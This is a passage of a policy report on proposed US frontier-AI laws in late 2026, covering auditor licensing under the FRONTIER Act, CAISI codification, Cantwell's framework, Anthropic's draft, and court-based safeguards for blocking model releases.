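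Release by default protects developers if officials don't reach a decision by the deadline, but testers may need more time for an unusually complicated model. De Mooy's option of a limited delay would solve this if officials had to justify each extension. Without that requirement, the deadline would do little to prevent long delays.

The FRONTIER Act would divide the work between the government and independent auditors. A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend development in an emergency, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, expects competing auditors to improve their methods faster than Congress could improve a statute. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose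 work proved unreliable.

Letting developers choose among the auditors could be dangerous, because they would need only one favourable opinion. Under that rule, four reviewers caught fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous projects in the redundancy arithmetic. Revoking licences may deter careless auditors, but it usually happens only after something has gone wrong. Having the government assign an auditor to each developer would be safer, though it would reduce the competition that Fathom wants.

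The bill would also concentrate power in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary already oversees chip exports and the new limits on renting chips abroad. Under the bill, the secretary would also license auditors and could halt a model. Electricity would be the only main control point clearly outside the department's authority. This arrangement is much closer to control by a single body than the bill's description as a system of independent verification suggests.

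In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain has mostly relied on existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields, and the government's AI update that month listed no bill on frontier models. A single AI regulator would give people one place to complain, but grid connections could still be left to Ofgem, the energy regulator, which knows far more about them.

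### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January 2027, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several AI proposals but calls the timing of any law uncertain.

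The most modest bills would write CAISI into law. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved one that would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, double the centre's 2026 appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a February Senate bill that would also put the centre into law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not require anyone to follow its advice.

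Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, would go further. Under her October framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers meet them before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the choice of that institute because its standards are usually voluntary. But these standards would be effectively mandatory if developers had to pass an audit against them before release. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Cantwell will chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would put her in a strong position to turn the framework into a bill.

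Anthropic has also circulated a draft. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would have made an order like the one against Fable 5 much harder to issue, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

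| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House bill on CAISI | Nobody new | Approved in committee; had not reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Senate bill on CAISI | Nobody new | Introduced in February |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte; full text of the new version unpublished in late November |
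| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in July; its sponsor plans to keep pushing it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause on advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Cantwell's framework | Not specified; audits before release | Outline only |
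| Anthropic's draft | The federal government, with a judge's approval | In circulation since October |

Each of these bills will lapse unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped in September to combine several of them into a package for a December vote.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would give different cabinet secretaries the power to shut down a dangerous model. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, the two secretaries could order shutdowns on different grounds. This would be useful if one of them hesitated, because the other could act. But the developer would need to know whether satisfying one secretary was enough to restore the model.

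Congress may also have trouble settling this. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Safeguards from free-speech law

American courts have long dealt with officials who must approve something before the public can see it. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and put the burden of proof on the censor. Four years later, in Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham, it required narrow, objective and definite standards for march permits.

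A model-release law could work in much the same way. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. By 31 March the agency must approve it or ask a judge to block it, using standards it published beforehand. The judge then has at most, say, two weeks to consider the request, and the model stays private during that time. If the government can't prove its case by then, the developer may release the model.

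Whether the Constitution requires any of these safeguards is unsettled. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on sharing weights regulate what a model can do rather than what it expresses, and that models generally express nothing. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are made from expression and have a good claim to be speech themselves. If courts accepted the second argument, the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Vagle advises including the safeguards either way, which is sensible because a deadline and a burden of proof also protect against mistakes unrelated to speech.

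### The need for secrecy and speed

National security officials have two serious objections. A public explanation of a jailbreak could teach attackers how to use it, and two weeks in court may be too long if an attack is already under way.

The government can keep a particular flaw secret and still publish its rules. De Mooy points out that it has long published the key lengths and processor speeds that trigger export controls while keeping some of its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that bring a model under review and keep the test questions secret. They could give the developer the details of a flaw privately and tell the public only that an order exists, what its general basis is and when it ends.

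The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A law on AI could likewise let one named official suspend a model immediately and give the government a week to justify the suspension to a judge in closed session.

That court has a reputation for approving nearly everything, partly because it usually hears only the government's side. Inviting a spy suspect to a hearing on whether to tap his phone would reveal the tap. But the developer of a suspended model already knows about the order, so its lawyers, with security clearance if necessary, could argue against it. Judges would still be inclined to defer to intelligence agencies on technical evidence, though a court-appointed outside expert could help reduce that deference.

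To respond quickly enough, officials sometimes also have to act before the danger is imminent. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to give them milder powers to use earlier, such as making a developer fix a weak safeguard. Judges could review these less strictly, because spending a week improving a filter harms a developer much less than losing the model.
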